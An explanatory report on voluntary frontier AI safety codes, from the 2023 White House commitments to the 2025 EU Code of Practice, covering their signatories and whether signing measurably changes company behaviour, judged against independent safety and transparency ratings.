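# Do signatories of voluntary AI safety codes behave differently?

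## What are the voluntary AI safety codes, and who has signed them?

A voluntary AI safety code is a published set of safety promises that a company may join or decline. Governments arranged most of the important ones, starting with the White House in July 2023. They mainly targeted frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A signatory is a company that has formally joined a code. Most companies have signed some codes and not others, so it always matters which code is meant.

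These codes refer constantly to two kinds of company document. A model report, also called a "system card" or "model card", comes out with a new model and describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards it added. A safety framework is a broader document in which a company explains how it will look for severe risks from its models (the usual example is help with building a biological weapon), what level of danger will lead it to act, and what it will then do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are two of the best known. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of these frameworks by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, dates the first ones to September 2023.

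All the codes combine promises to publish with promises to act, but outsiders can easily check only what a company publishes. A company can publish an excellent framework and ignore it, or test its models carefully without publishing anything.

### The White House commitments (July 2023)

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. The companies would red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, with help from independent experts. The tests would cover risks including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and whether a model can copy itself. The companies would share information about risks with governments and each other. They would guard their unreleased model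 weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to run the model, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would develop ways for people to identify AI-generated sound and images. They would publish a report on every significant new model within scope, including its safety tests and limitations. The last two promises, to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change, are so loose that it is hard to see how a large AI company could break them.

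The promises about particular models cover only those "within scope", meaning models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". GPT-4 and Claude 2 are among the examples given of that frontier, but it is unclear from the text whether the bar stays where it was in July 2023 or moves up with each new release. If it stays, the promises cover almost every major model since then. If it moves, a company that releases a model slightly behind the best one has not promised a report on it.

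The text appoints no one to check compliance and sets no deadline or penalty. The companies meant the promises to last only until regulation covered substantially the same ground, and the administration described them as a first step towards binding rules.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight companies that joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Several of these companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, are large software companies rather than frontier developers, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to the share of frontier developers covered.

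Soon after the July announcement, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not agreed on how to decide whether to release a model's weights for anyone to download, or said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. Under the eight promises alone, a company could find something alarming in testing, report it and still release the model.

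### The Seoul commitments (May 2024)

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, went straight at that second gap. The sixteen original signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The terms appear in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents. Each company would:

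- set thresholds at which the severe risks of a model become intolerable unless the company reduces them, and explain how it chose those thresholds;
- describe how it will keep risks below them;
- set out what it will do if a model reaches or crosses one;
- in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risk down.

That last item is a promise about conduct that goes well beyond anything in the White House text. It applies only to "frontier AI", which the drafters defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. So what a signatory has committed to again depends on what it builds.

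The Seoul text also repeats the eight White House promises, in nearly the same words, as current best practice. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) never joined the White House commitments, but they took on much the same list in Seoul.

The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit justifies. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge whether they follow their frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by saying that no outsiders are involved.

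The original sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the addition of four companies on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, highlighted the growth in Chinese membership.

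### The Chinese industry commitments (December 2024)

Zhipu was the only Chinese company in the original Seoul group. The organisers had approached others, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Seven months later 17 Chinese companies signed a code of their own, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all signed, as did Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, MiniMax and 01.AI. (DeepSeek is easy to overlook in English, since the translation in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) turns its name into "DeepQuest". Singer confirms that it signed.)

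Signatories promised to appoint someone responsible for safety, red-team their models before releasing or updating them, protect training data and user data, test their infrastructure for security holes, tell the public about their models' capabilities and limitations, and do research on the risks of newer systems such as AI agents. Much of this overlaps with the other codes. Singer finds some of the wording identical to that of the Seoul commitments and thinks the drafters drew on them directly.

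The codes differ mostly in how they treat severe risk. The Chinese companies agreed to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but did not promise to publish a safety framework with thresholds, or to stop work on a model whose risks they cannot control. Their code is more detailed than Seoul's on data security, infrastructure and precautions for openly released models. Singer suggests a political reason for the lack of red lines, which could have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it embraced AI.

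It is also less clear what "voluntary" means here. The think tank that announced the commitments, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is under the industry ministry. Singer notes that earlier work by the same alliance preceded binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a Chinese company might reasonably treat such a promise as advance notice of regulation. Still, the text does not set up an inspector and mentions only oversight by "all stakeholders".

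In July 2025 a network of Chinese AI safety institutions launched an expanded version that added a promise of international cooperation and more on the misuse of frontier systems. CAICT's announcement, which the Chinese security site Secrss reposted as *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), also covered carrying out the promises through disclosure and testing. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. A reader commented on the article that the new version was a work plan companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had disclosed that month how it was carrying out the first version. CAICT's announcement has no list of signatories, which gives the reader's account some support. It is not in dispute that DeepSeek signed the first version in December 2024.

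### The Hiroshima reports (February 2025)

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency and produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The public record comes from the code's reporting framework, which the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Joining consists of answering a long questionnaire about how an organisation assesses risks, handles vulnerabilities and governs its systems, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

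Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. Organisations must report again every year to stay on the public list, and the OECD may also remove one whose conduct is inconsistent with its report. It is unclear how the OECD would learn of such conduct unless a journalist or a court revealed it.

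Organizations filed 25 reports in the first round. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft filed in April 2025, and Amazon filed in October 2025. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea also filed, which suggests that a wide range of organizations can take part. More reports, including new ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, appeared in October 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not filed by 19 November 2026, according to the OECD's public list.

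### The EU Code of Practice (July 2025)

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so unlike the other Western codes, it is tied to a statute. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security is only for the few companies with the most advanced models.

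The safety chapter is far more specific than the White House or Seoul texts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also give independent evaluators free access to their models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to regulators on tight deadlines, within two days if the incidents affect critical infrastructure.

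A signatory of the EU code must also give documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. The office gets the unredacted framework within five business days of its completion, and a model report before release. The model report is separate from the system card that a company posts on its website. The public may get only summaries, and only when publishing them helps to reduce risk. Someone judging a company by its public documents could therefore miss much of what the code has changed, if it has changed anything.

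Of the bodies that check compliance with these codes, only the European Commission's AI Office has legal powers. The Commission's powers to demand information or order a recall were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2026, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many smaller European firms for which the safety chapter probably has no practical meaning. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the law's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta is not on the list.

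### Who signed what

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine developers and tracks their positions on the Seoul, Hiroshima and EU codes. The table adds the White House and Chinese commitments. "Google" includes Google DeepMind, since the parent company signed.

| Developer | White House | Seoul | Chinese commitments | Hiroshima report | EU code |
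|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | No | Filed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | No | Filed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | No | Filed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | No | None | Declined |
| xAI | No | Signed | No | None | Safety chapter only |
| Mistral | No | Signed | No | None | Signed |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | No | Signed | Signed | None | No public position |
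| Alibaba | No | No | Signed | None | No public position |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Signed | None | No public position |

Every company in the table has signed at least one code. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the two developers that look like holdouts from a Western perspective, have each signed a code that overlaps heavily with Seoul's. Among companies outside the index, Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere have joined all four Western codes, and Nvidia has signed both the White House and Seoul commitments. In September 2026, six companies, including xAI and Meta, joined a new White House commitment (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a French one in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

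Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, may be the closest thing to a frontier developer that has signed none of the five codes in the table. Singer was already comparing its reasoning models with OpenAI's in January 2025. Moonshot is on none of the signatory lists, but it may have joined the Chinese code later, because that list names only the "first companies to sign".

There is no clean group of non-signatories to compare with the signatories, only companies that stayed out of one code or another, often for reasons that have little to do with safety. Both companies in the table that did not sign the Seoul commitments are Chinese. The three Chinese developers have not filed Hiroshima reports, and the Future of Life Institute notes that they are not from a G7 country. That does not fully explain the missing reports, as Indian, Israeli and South Korean organisations have filed. The same three developers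 have taken no public position on the EU code, which could mean anything from quiet refusal to lack of interest. Meta had already signed the White House and Seoul commitments, but it is the only one of the nine companies on record as declining the EU code outright.

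## How can the effect of signing be told apart from the kind of company that signs?

If the signatories of a code are more careful than other companies, the code may have made them careful, or careful companies may have been more willing to sign. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments on public evidence that they had kept their promises. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had made the same eight promises and had more than 15 months to act on them before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business already fitted the promises better. Since two groups of signatories can differ by 24 points, a similar gap between signatories and non-signatories would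 be very weak evidence that the code had changed anyone's behaviour.

### Three explanations

A company may sign because it already follows most of the code, or it may sign and then change what it does. It may also sign to influence what governments and the public believe about it, whether or not it behaves differently. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of behavior over time.

| If signing mainly... | Before signing | After signing |
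|---|---|---|
| reflects practice | Signatories are already ahead | The gap does not grow |
| changes practice | There may or may not be a gap | Signatories improve by more than the others |
| sends a message | There need not be a gap | Signatories do not gain on the others, or gain only on things outsiders can see |

Outsiders can see some changes, such as a published safety framework or a longer model report. A company that signed only for show might make these changes without securing its model weights any better or becoming more willing to delay a release.

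More than one of these explanations can be true of the same company. It might sign a code it mostly meets already, make two or three changes to meet the rest, and get good press for signing. Research therefore needs to estimate how much of the gap between signatories and other companies each explanation accounts for.

### Splitting the gap

The gap has two parts:

observed gap = effect of signing on signatories + gap that would have existed anyway

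The gap that would have existed anyway is the selection effect. To put this in symbols, let S₁ be the signatories' average score after signing, and N₀ the non-signatories' average at the same time. Let S₀ be the score the signatories would have had at that time if they had never signed. Then:

S₁ − N₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₀ − N₀)

This is always true because S₀ cancels out. Nobody can observe S₀, since the signatories did sign, so every method of estimating the effect of signing is a way of guessing S₀.

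A common assumption is that, without the code, signatories would have improved as much as non-signatories did. Economists call this "parallel trends", and they call the method based on it "difference-in-differences". The example below uses invented scores out of 100.

| Invented scores | Year before signing | Year after signing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Non-signatories | 40 | 50 | +10 |
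| Gap | 20 | 25 | +5 |

The non-signatories gained 10 points without signing anything, so the method assumes that the signatories would have gone from 60 to 70 anyway. S₀ is therefore 70, and the effect of signing is 75 − 70 = 5 points. The other 20 points of the gap in later scores are due to selection. Comparing only the later scores would put the effect at 25 points, and looking only at the signatories' gain would put it at 15.

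In another invented year, two years before signing, the signatories scored 45 and the others 30, a gap of 15 points. The gap was 20 points a year before signing and 25 a year after. It grew by five points before anyone signed and by another five afterwards, so the code probably did nothing and the signatories were improving faster all along. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) makes the general point that when the two groups' trends would have differed anyway, the estimate mixes that difference with the effect.

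The usual safeguard is to look at several earlier years. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026), for example, proposes ranking the change in the gap after the event against the changes in earlier periods to see whether it is unusual. The change in the invented example is not unusual by this test.

For AI codes, there is hardly any data from the years before companies signed. Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories once, using information up to the end of 2024, and scored no non-signatories. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose, first appeared in October 2023, three months after the first White House signatures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. But much of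 the 2024 rise came from a new procedure that let companies submit previously unpublished information, and the 2025 edition used substantially different indicators. A before-and-after comparison across these editions would therefore partly measure changes in the index.

Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than non-signatories in 2025. Signing can hardly explain most of that gap, because companies and researchers compiled the reports behind the scores in May and June, before the EU published the code on 10 July. Companies could update their entries in August and September, however, so signing could still have affected some scores.

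### The argument over an IMF treaty

Political scientists have faced the same question about treaties. Countries mostly keep the treaties they sign, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that high compliance often means that states wrote a treaty requiring little more than they would have done without it.

The dispute over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement is the best guide to this problem with AI codes. Article VIII commits a country to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other routine international bills. Members can decline it and stay under a "transitional" arrangement with no time limit. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, estimated that a new member had about an even chance of accepting within 31 years. A country that accepts cannot withdraw, so Article VIII is more binding than an AI code.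 But the IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach. It also publishes data on which countries restrict currency, so researchers can study what governments did as well as what they promised.

Simmons used those data for 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. She adjusted for economic growth, the balance of payments, currency reserves, IMF loans, swings in trade prices and the time since a country last had restrictions. After these adjustments, a country that had not accepted Article VIII had an 87% chance of restricting currency in a given year, compared with 69% for a similar country that had. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restrictions and had almost disappeared after six. Simmons attributed the difference to reputation, arguing that a government has more to lose with investors if it breaks a public legal promise.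 She acknowledged in a footnote that countries do not accept the obligation at random and that her analysis of its effect did not model this.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data to examine what countries did before they signed. Among those that eventually accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signing. After adjustment for economic conditions, countries in those four years were already behaving like signatories. This is partly because IMF staff first pressed a country to remove its restrictions, and usually urged it to sign only once it had done so.

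Von Stein compared the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. The sick take it and the healthy don't, so a later comparison of their health confuses the effect of the drug with the effect of the disease. Researchers can adjust for some differences between countries that sign and countries that don't, such as economic growth, but nobody has a direct measure of how committed a finance minister is to open markets. Von Stein therefore built a model with three linked equations, one for which countries sign and one each for how signatories and non-signatories behave. The model allows unmeasured reasons for signing to be correlated with unmeasured reasons for avoiding restrictions.

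Among signatories, the two were strongly linked. Once the model accounted for this, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein attributed between 31% and 95% of the effect found by the standard method to selection. On this view, Article VIII worked mostly as a screen. Preparing to sign was demanding enough to deter governments that did not intend to comply, so investors could learn something from a signature even if it hardly constrained anyone. The explanations in the table above can therefore overlap, because a signature can both reflect existing practice and be an honest signal.

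Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain countries, so evidence of screening does not rule out an effect. They also thought the treaty might have caused the improvement before signing, since a government that plans to sign has good reason to remove restrictions first. Von Stein had anticipated this objection. If governments were removing restrictions to protect their reputations after signing, it is odd that they were more likely to bring them back in later years than in the year they signed. And more than four years before signing, countries that would eventually sign already differed from those that never did, so they seem to have been a different kind of country.

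Simmons and Hopkins did better on the statistics. They kept von Stein's model and removed only the correction for hidden selection. For countries that had restricted currency in the past year, the estimated effect rose from 9.8 to 13.7 points, so the correction accounted for only about four points. Most of the remaining difference from Simmons's original figures came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time. They also argued that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which made the model's estimates unreliable regardless of how much data it used.

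Their own method was to match each signing with a six-year period in which a country had the same record of restrictions and a similar economy but did not sign. They also tried to account for political will, using a country's openness to foreign capital, its membership of the world trade system and its level of democracy. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signings, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than the matched non-signatories, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

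That interval is wide enough to include both von Stein's 13 points and Simmons's 27. Simmons and Hopkins also conceded that matching assumes there is no hidden selection, which was von Stein's concern. And the countries they matched look unusual. In one of their matched samples, the share of signatories with restrictions fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% in the four years before signing, so most of these countries still had restrictions to remove. The 24-point estimate may not apply to a country that had already removed its restrictions, or to an AI company that signs a description of its existing policies.

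Article VIII probably had some effect in the first year or so, and selection probably explains a good part of the original gap, but nobody settled how much each contributed.

### Why AI codes are a harder case

The IMF researchers had 3,100 yearly observations, whereas the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine AI developers, seven of which signed the Seoul commitments. With groups this small, ordinary statistical tests too often find effects that don't exist. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) simulated a treatment with no effect, using 100 untreated cases for comparison. A standard test should have reported an effect 5% of the time, but it did so 15% of the time with five treated cases and 84% of the time with one. A single case can't show how much similar cases vary, however many cases are in the other group. In the EU code comparison, Meta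 is the only non-signatory, so comparing it with the signatories mostly shows how Meta differs from other companies.

It isn't obvious who counts as a signatory. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter of the EU code, tied for last place in the 2025 transparency index, with 14 points out of 100. Counting it as a signatory lowers the group's average on transparency, where xAI declined to make any commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published the safety framework they promised. DeepSeek and Alibaba count as non-signatories of Seoul, although they made similar promises in China. These cases make the two groups more alike than their labels suggest, which would tend to hide any effect of signing.

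Laws can also distort the comparison. Meta has to obey the EU's AI Act whether or not it signs the code, though *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies can choose other ways to comply. Difference-in-differences would remove a law's effect if the law improved every company by the same amount, but a law matters more to a company with a large European business than to one with hardly any. If the companies with more at stake in Europe are also more likely to sign, the law's effect will be mistaken for the code's. The code could also look useless even if it helped signatories act sooner, because the law may lead non-signatories to do the same things.

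Non-signatories can also copy signatories, which Simmons found was common among governments. When the share of a region's countries under Article VIII rose by ten percentage points, the rate at which the remaining countries accepted it rose by about 31%. In the invented example, suppose that half of the non-signatories' ten-point improvement came from copying companies that had signed. Without the code, both groups would have gained only five points, so the true effect on signatories is ten points, but the method still gives five. The more a code influences the whole industry, the more this comparison understates its effect.

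*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI lab weakens its safety standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to do the same. Signatories and non-signatories could then both lower their standards while the gap between them stays the same.

The worst problem is that most available scores measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point for part of its promise only when they found a public document from the company showing that it had kept that part. They acknowledge that a company may have done the work and published nothing. Disclosure scores can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. In the 2025 transparency index, companies gained 9.7 points on average after seeing their first scores and discussing them with the researchers, nearly twice the "effect" in the invented example.

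An organisation can produce better documents without having better controls. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that filed Hiroshima reports, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched practice.

If a code led companies to write more and do nothing else, signatories would pull ahead on disclosure scores after signing, just as they would if the code had made them safer. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what companies did. Wang and colleagues suggest a modest improvement, which is for companies to report, six months after signing, what they did about each promise and whether they made any changes they would not have made otherwise. Companies would still be assessing themselves, but outsiders would have specific claims they could try to check.

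## Do signatories score higher in independent ratings?

Companies that signed the EU code score higher on average, but almost all of the difference comes from three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In an independent rating, outsiders score companies against a fixed list of indicators, mostly using public documents. The broadest one on AI safety is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

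### How the safety index works

For its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute picked nine companies based on a leaderboard of model performance and their continued investment in advanced models. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company and was not in the previous edition.

Staff then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used model reports, research papers, benchmark results and press coverage. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

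Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence and gave letter grades on the American scale, where an A is 4 points, a C is 2 and an F is 0. Each reviewer graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | EU code |
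|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Signed |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Declined |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | No |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | No |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – | Signed |

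Nobody does well. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+, and the bottom three companies fail.

### What the averages show

The four full signatories of the EU code average 1.82 and the other five companies 0.84. The seven Seoul signatories average 1.45, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two that did not sign, average 0.67. The same sum for all five codes gives:

| Code | Signatories | Other companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
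| White House | 2.07 | 0.64 | +1.43 |
| Seoul | 1.45 | 0.67 | +0.78 |
| Chinese commitments | 0.74 | 1.54 | −0.80 |
| Hiroshima reports | 2.32 | 0.75 | +1.56 |
| EU code (full signatories) | 1.82 | 0.84 | +0.98 |

The White House row gives reason to doubt that signing caused the gaps in the other rows. The White House commitments are three years old and vague, and no one enforces them, yet their four signatories in the index are the top four companies. The EU code is much more detailed, but the gap between its signatories and the other companies is smaller. If signing caused the gaps, the more demanding code should have the larger one. The White House signatories probably score higher because they are established American developers, which have had more time and money to build safety teams. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which signed the Chinese commitments, score 0.80 points lower than the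 other companies, and it is implausible that signing made them less careful.

Mistral and Meta don't fit the pattern. Mistral signed both the EU and Seoul codes and came last, with an F in five of the six domains. Meta declined the EU code and came fourth. The reviewers could grade Meta on a safety framework with detailed scenarios of how its models could cause harm, rewards for outsiders who find flaws that could lead to catastrophe, and more testing than before. Mistral has published no safety framework, and the reviewers found that its leaders consistently played down the risks of advanced AI. Meta's 0.99-point lead over Mistral is as large as the average gap between EU signatories and the rest.

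Without the top three companies, Mistral is the only full EU signatory left. It scores 0.33, while the five others still average 0.84. The Seoul gap falls from 0.78 to about 0.1. So the index contains hardly any evidence that signatories outside the top three score better than non-signatories.

### Could the gap be chance?

Of the 126 ways to pick four companies out of nine, only six (4.8%) give an average as high as that of the four EU signatories. It would be a mistake to treat this as a statistically significant result, even though 4.8% is just under the 5% threshold that researchers often use.

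Each of the six groups contains the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus one of the other six. Mistral has the lowest score, so swapping it for another company can only raise the average. The result therefore depends only on the top three all having signed.

It also treats every group of four companies as equally likely to have signed. But the companies decided for themselves whether to sign, so even a tiny percentage could not rule out a selection effect.

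The result also depends on which companies count as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, but that chapter is the most relevant to a safety index. Counting xAI as a signatory shrinks the EU gap to 0.70 points, and 15 of the 126 possible groups of five companies (12%) do at least as well. For the Seoul commitments, 6 of 36 possible groups (17%) do. Reporting only the comparison that falls below 5% would mislead readers.

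### Does the index reward companies for signing?

Three of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company filed a Hiroshima report, signed the EU code and signed the Seoul commitments. A company that signs more codes will therefore tend to score slightly higher even if it changes nothing else.

Signing a code also affected the grades for safety frameworks. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have no framework, so the institute filled their columns in the evidence sheets with passages from codes they had signed, marked as for reference only. The reviewers gave some credit for signing anyway, although one dismissed the commitments as "generic". The credit must have been small, because DeepSeek and Mistral still got an F.

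The evidence sheets also put passages of the EU code and American state laws beside many of the indicators, to give reviewers an idea of what regulators expect. Reviewers did not have to grade against these passages, but a company that organises its documents around the EU code may look better to someone who has just read the code.

The reviewers used no fixed weights, so it is impossible to recalculate the score without the three signature indicators. The alternative is to drop both affected domains and use the other four. The institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, and converting them to numbers gives somewhat lower scores than the official totals, but it does so for all nine companies.

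| Domain | EU signatories | Others | Seoul signatories | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.73 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 0.00 |
| Current harms | 1.68 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Existential safety | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.68 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 0.35 |
| Average of the four | 1.49 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.39 |

With letter grades converted the same way, the EU gap is 1.08 points across all six domains and 1.05 across these four. The Seoul gap falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Giving credit for signing is a flaw in the index, but it does not explain why EU signatories score higher.

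EU signatories have a big lead in the risk assessment domain, which is meant to cover tests that companies have run, not tests they have promised. But Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F because they offered little of substance to assess, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell bad practice from bad disclosure.

The current harms domain depends much less on what a company chooses to publish. It includes safety benchmarks, which measure how a model responds to attempts to get it to do harmful things, as well as protections against misuse and the company's record of serious incidents. This domain is the closest to conduct, and it has the smallest gap for both codes. For Seoul, the gap is 0.1 points. Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C−, while Meta got a D− and xAI and Mistral each got an F.

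That is only weak evidence that signatories are better at documenting safety than at achieving it. Reviewers marked companies down for lawsuits over deaths and for military work, and a company with hundreds of millions of users is more likely to be sued. The leading American companies could be more careful per user and still have a worse record. Benchmarks have the opposite weakness, since reviewers considered a good result little more than basic functionality.

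### Did signatories improve more between editions?

Three full EU signatories appear in both the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the Summer 2026 edition. Their average score fell by 0.04 points between the two editions, while the average for the five other companies fell by 0.24. A difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of signing would be +0.20 points.

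The signatories' growing lead is not good evidence that signing the EU code raised their scores. They had already signed by November 2025, so there is no score from before they signed to compare with. Their average fell by 0.04, and their lead grew because xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point. The average for the other three companies in the comparison group, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba, also fell by 0.04.

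It is hard to say how much of the fall reflects worse behaviour. DeepSeek's risk assessment grade went from D to F, but it is not obvious that the company did anything worse in those seven months. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined. The institute had also added two indicators on current harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use.

xAI answered the survey only for the Winter edition, and Meta only for the Summer one. Between the two editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Some of this change is probably due to survey participation, which is itself an indicator and gives reviewers more evidence. There were also other reasons, including Meta's new safety framework and the sexualised images of real people, among them minors, that users made with xAI's Grok.

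Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, even though reviewers criticised the company for weakening its promise to pause development. A single grade covers both how detailed a framework is and how binding it is, so the grade can rise even when the commitments become weaker.

### What the transparency index adds

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index is a useful second measure because it scores companies on yes-or-no questions, with no panel forming an overall impression. Wan and colleagues asked 100 questions about what each of 13 companies discloses: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on how people use it and how the company handles problems. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time.

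IBM scored 95 out of 100, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and Mistral 18, and xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26.

The seven companies that fully signed the EU code average 49.4 points, and the other six average 30.5. Wan and colleagues also count xAI as a signatory, which narrows the gap from 18.9 points to 11.2. They do not think the code caused any of the gap.

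IBM accounts for much of the gap. Without it, the full signatories lead by 11.3 points, or by 4.1 if xAI is counted as a full signatory. The eight signatories of the Seoul commitments average 39.9, lower than the 42.0 average of the five other companies. Writer and AI21 Labs never signed the Seoul commitments, but they disclose much more than most companies that did.

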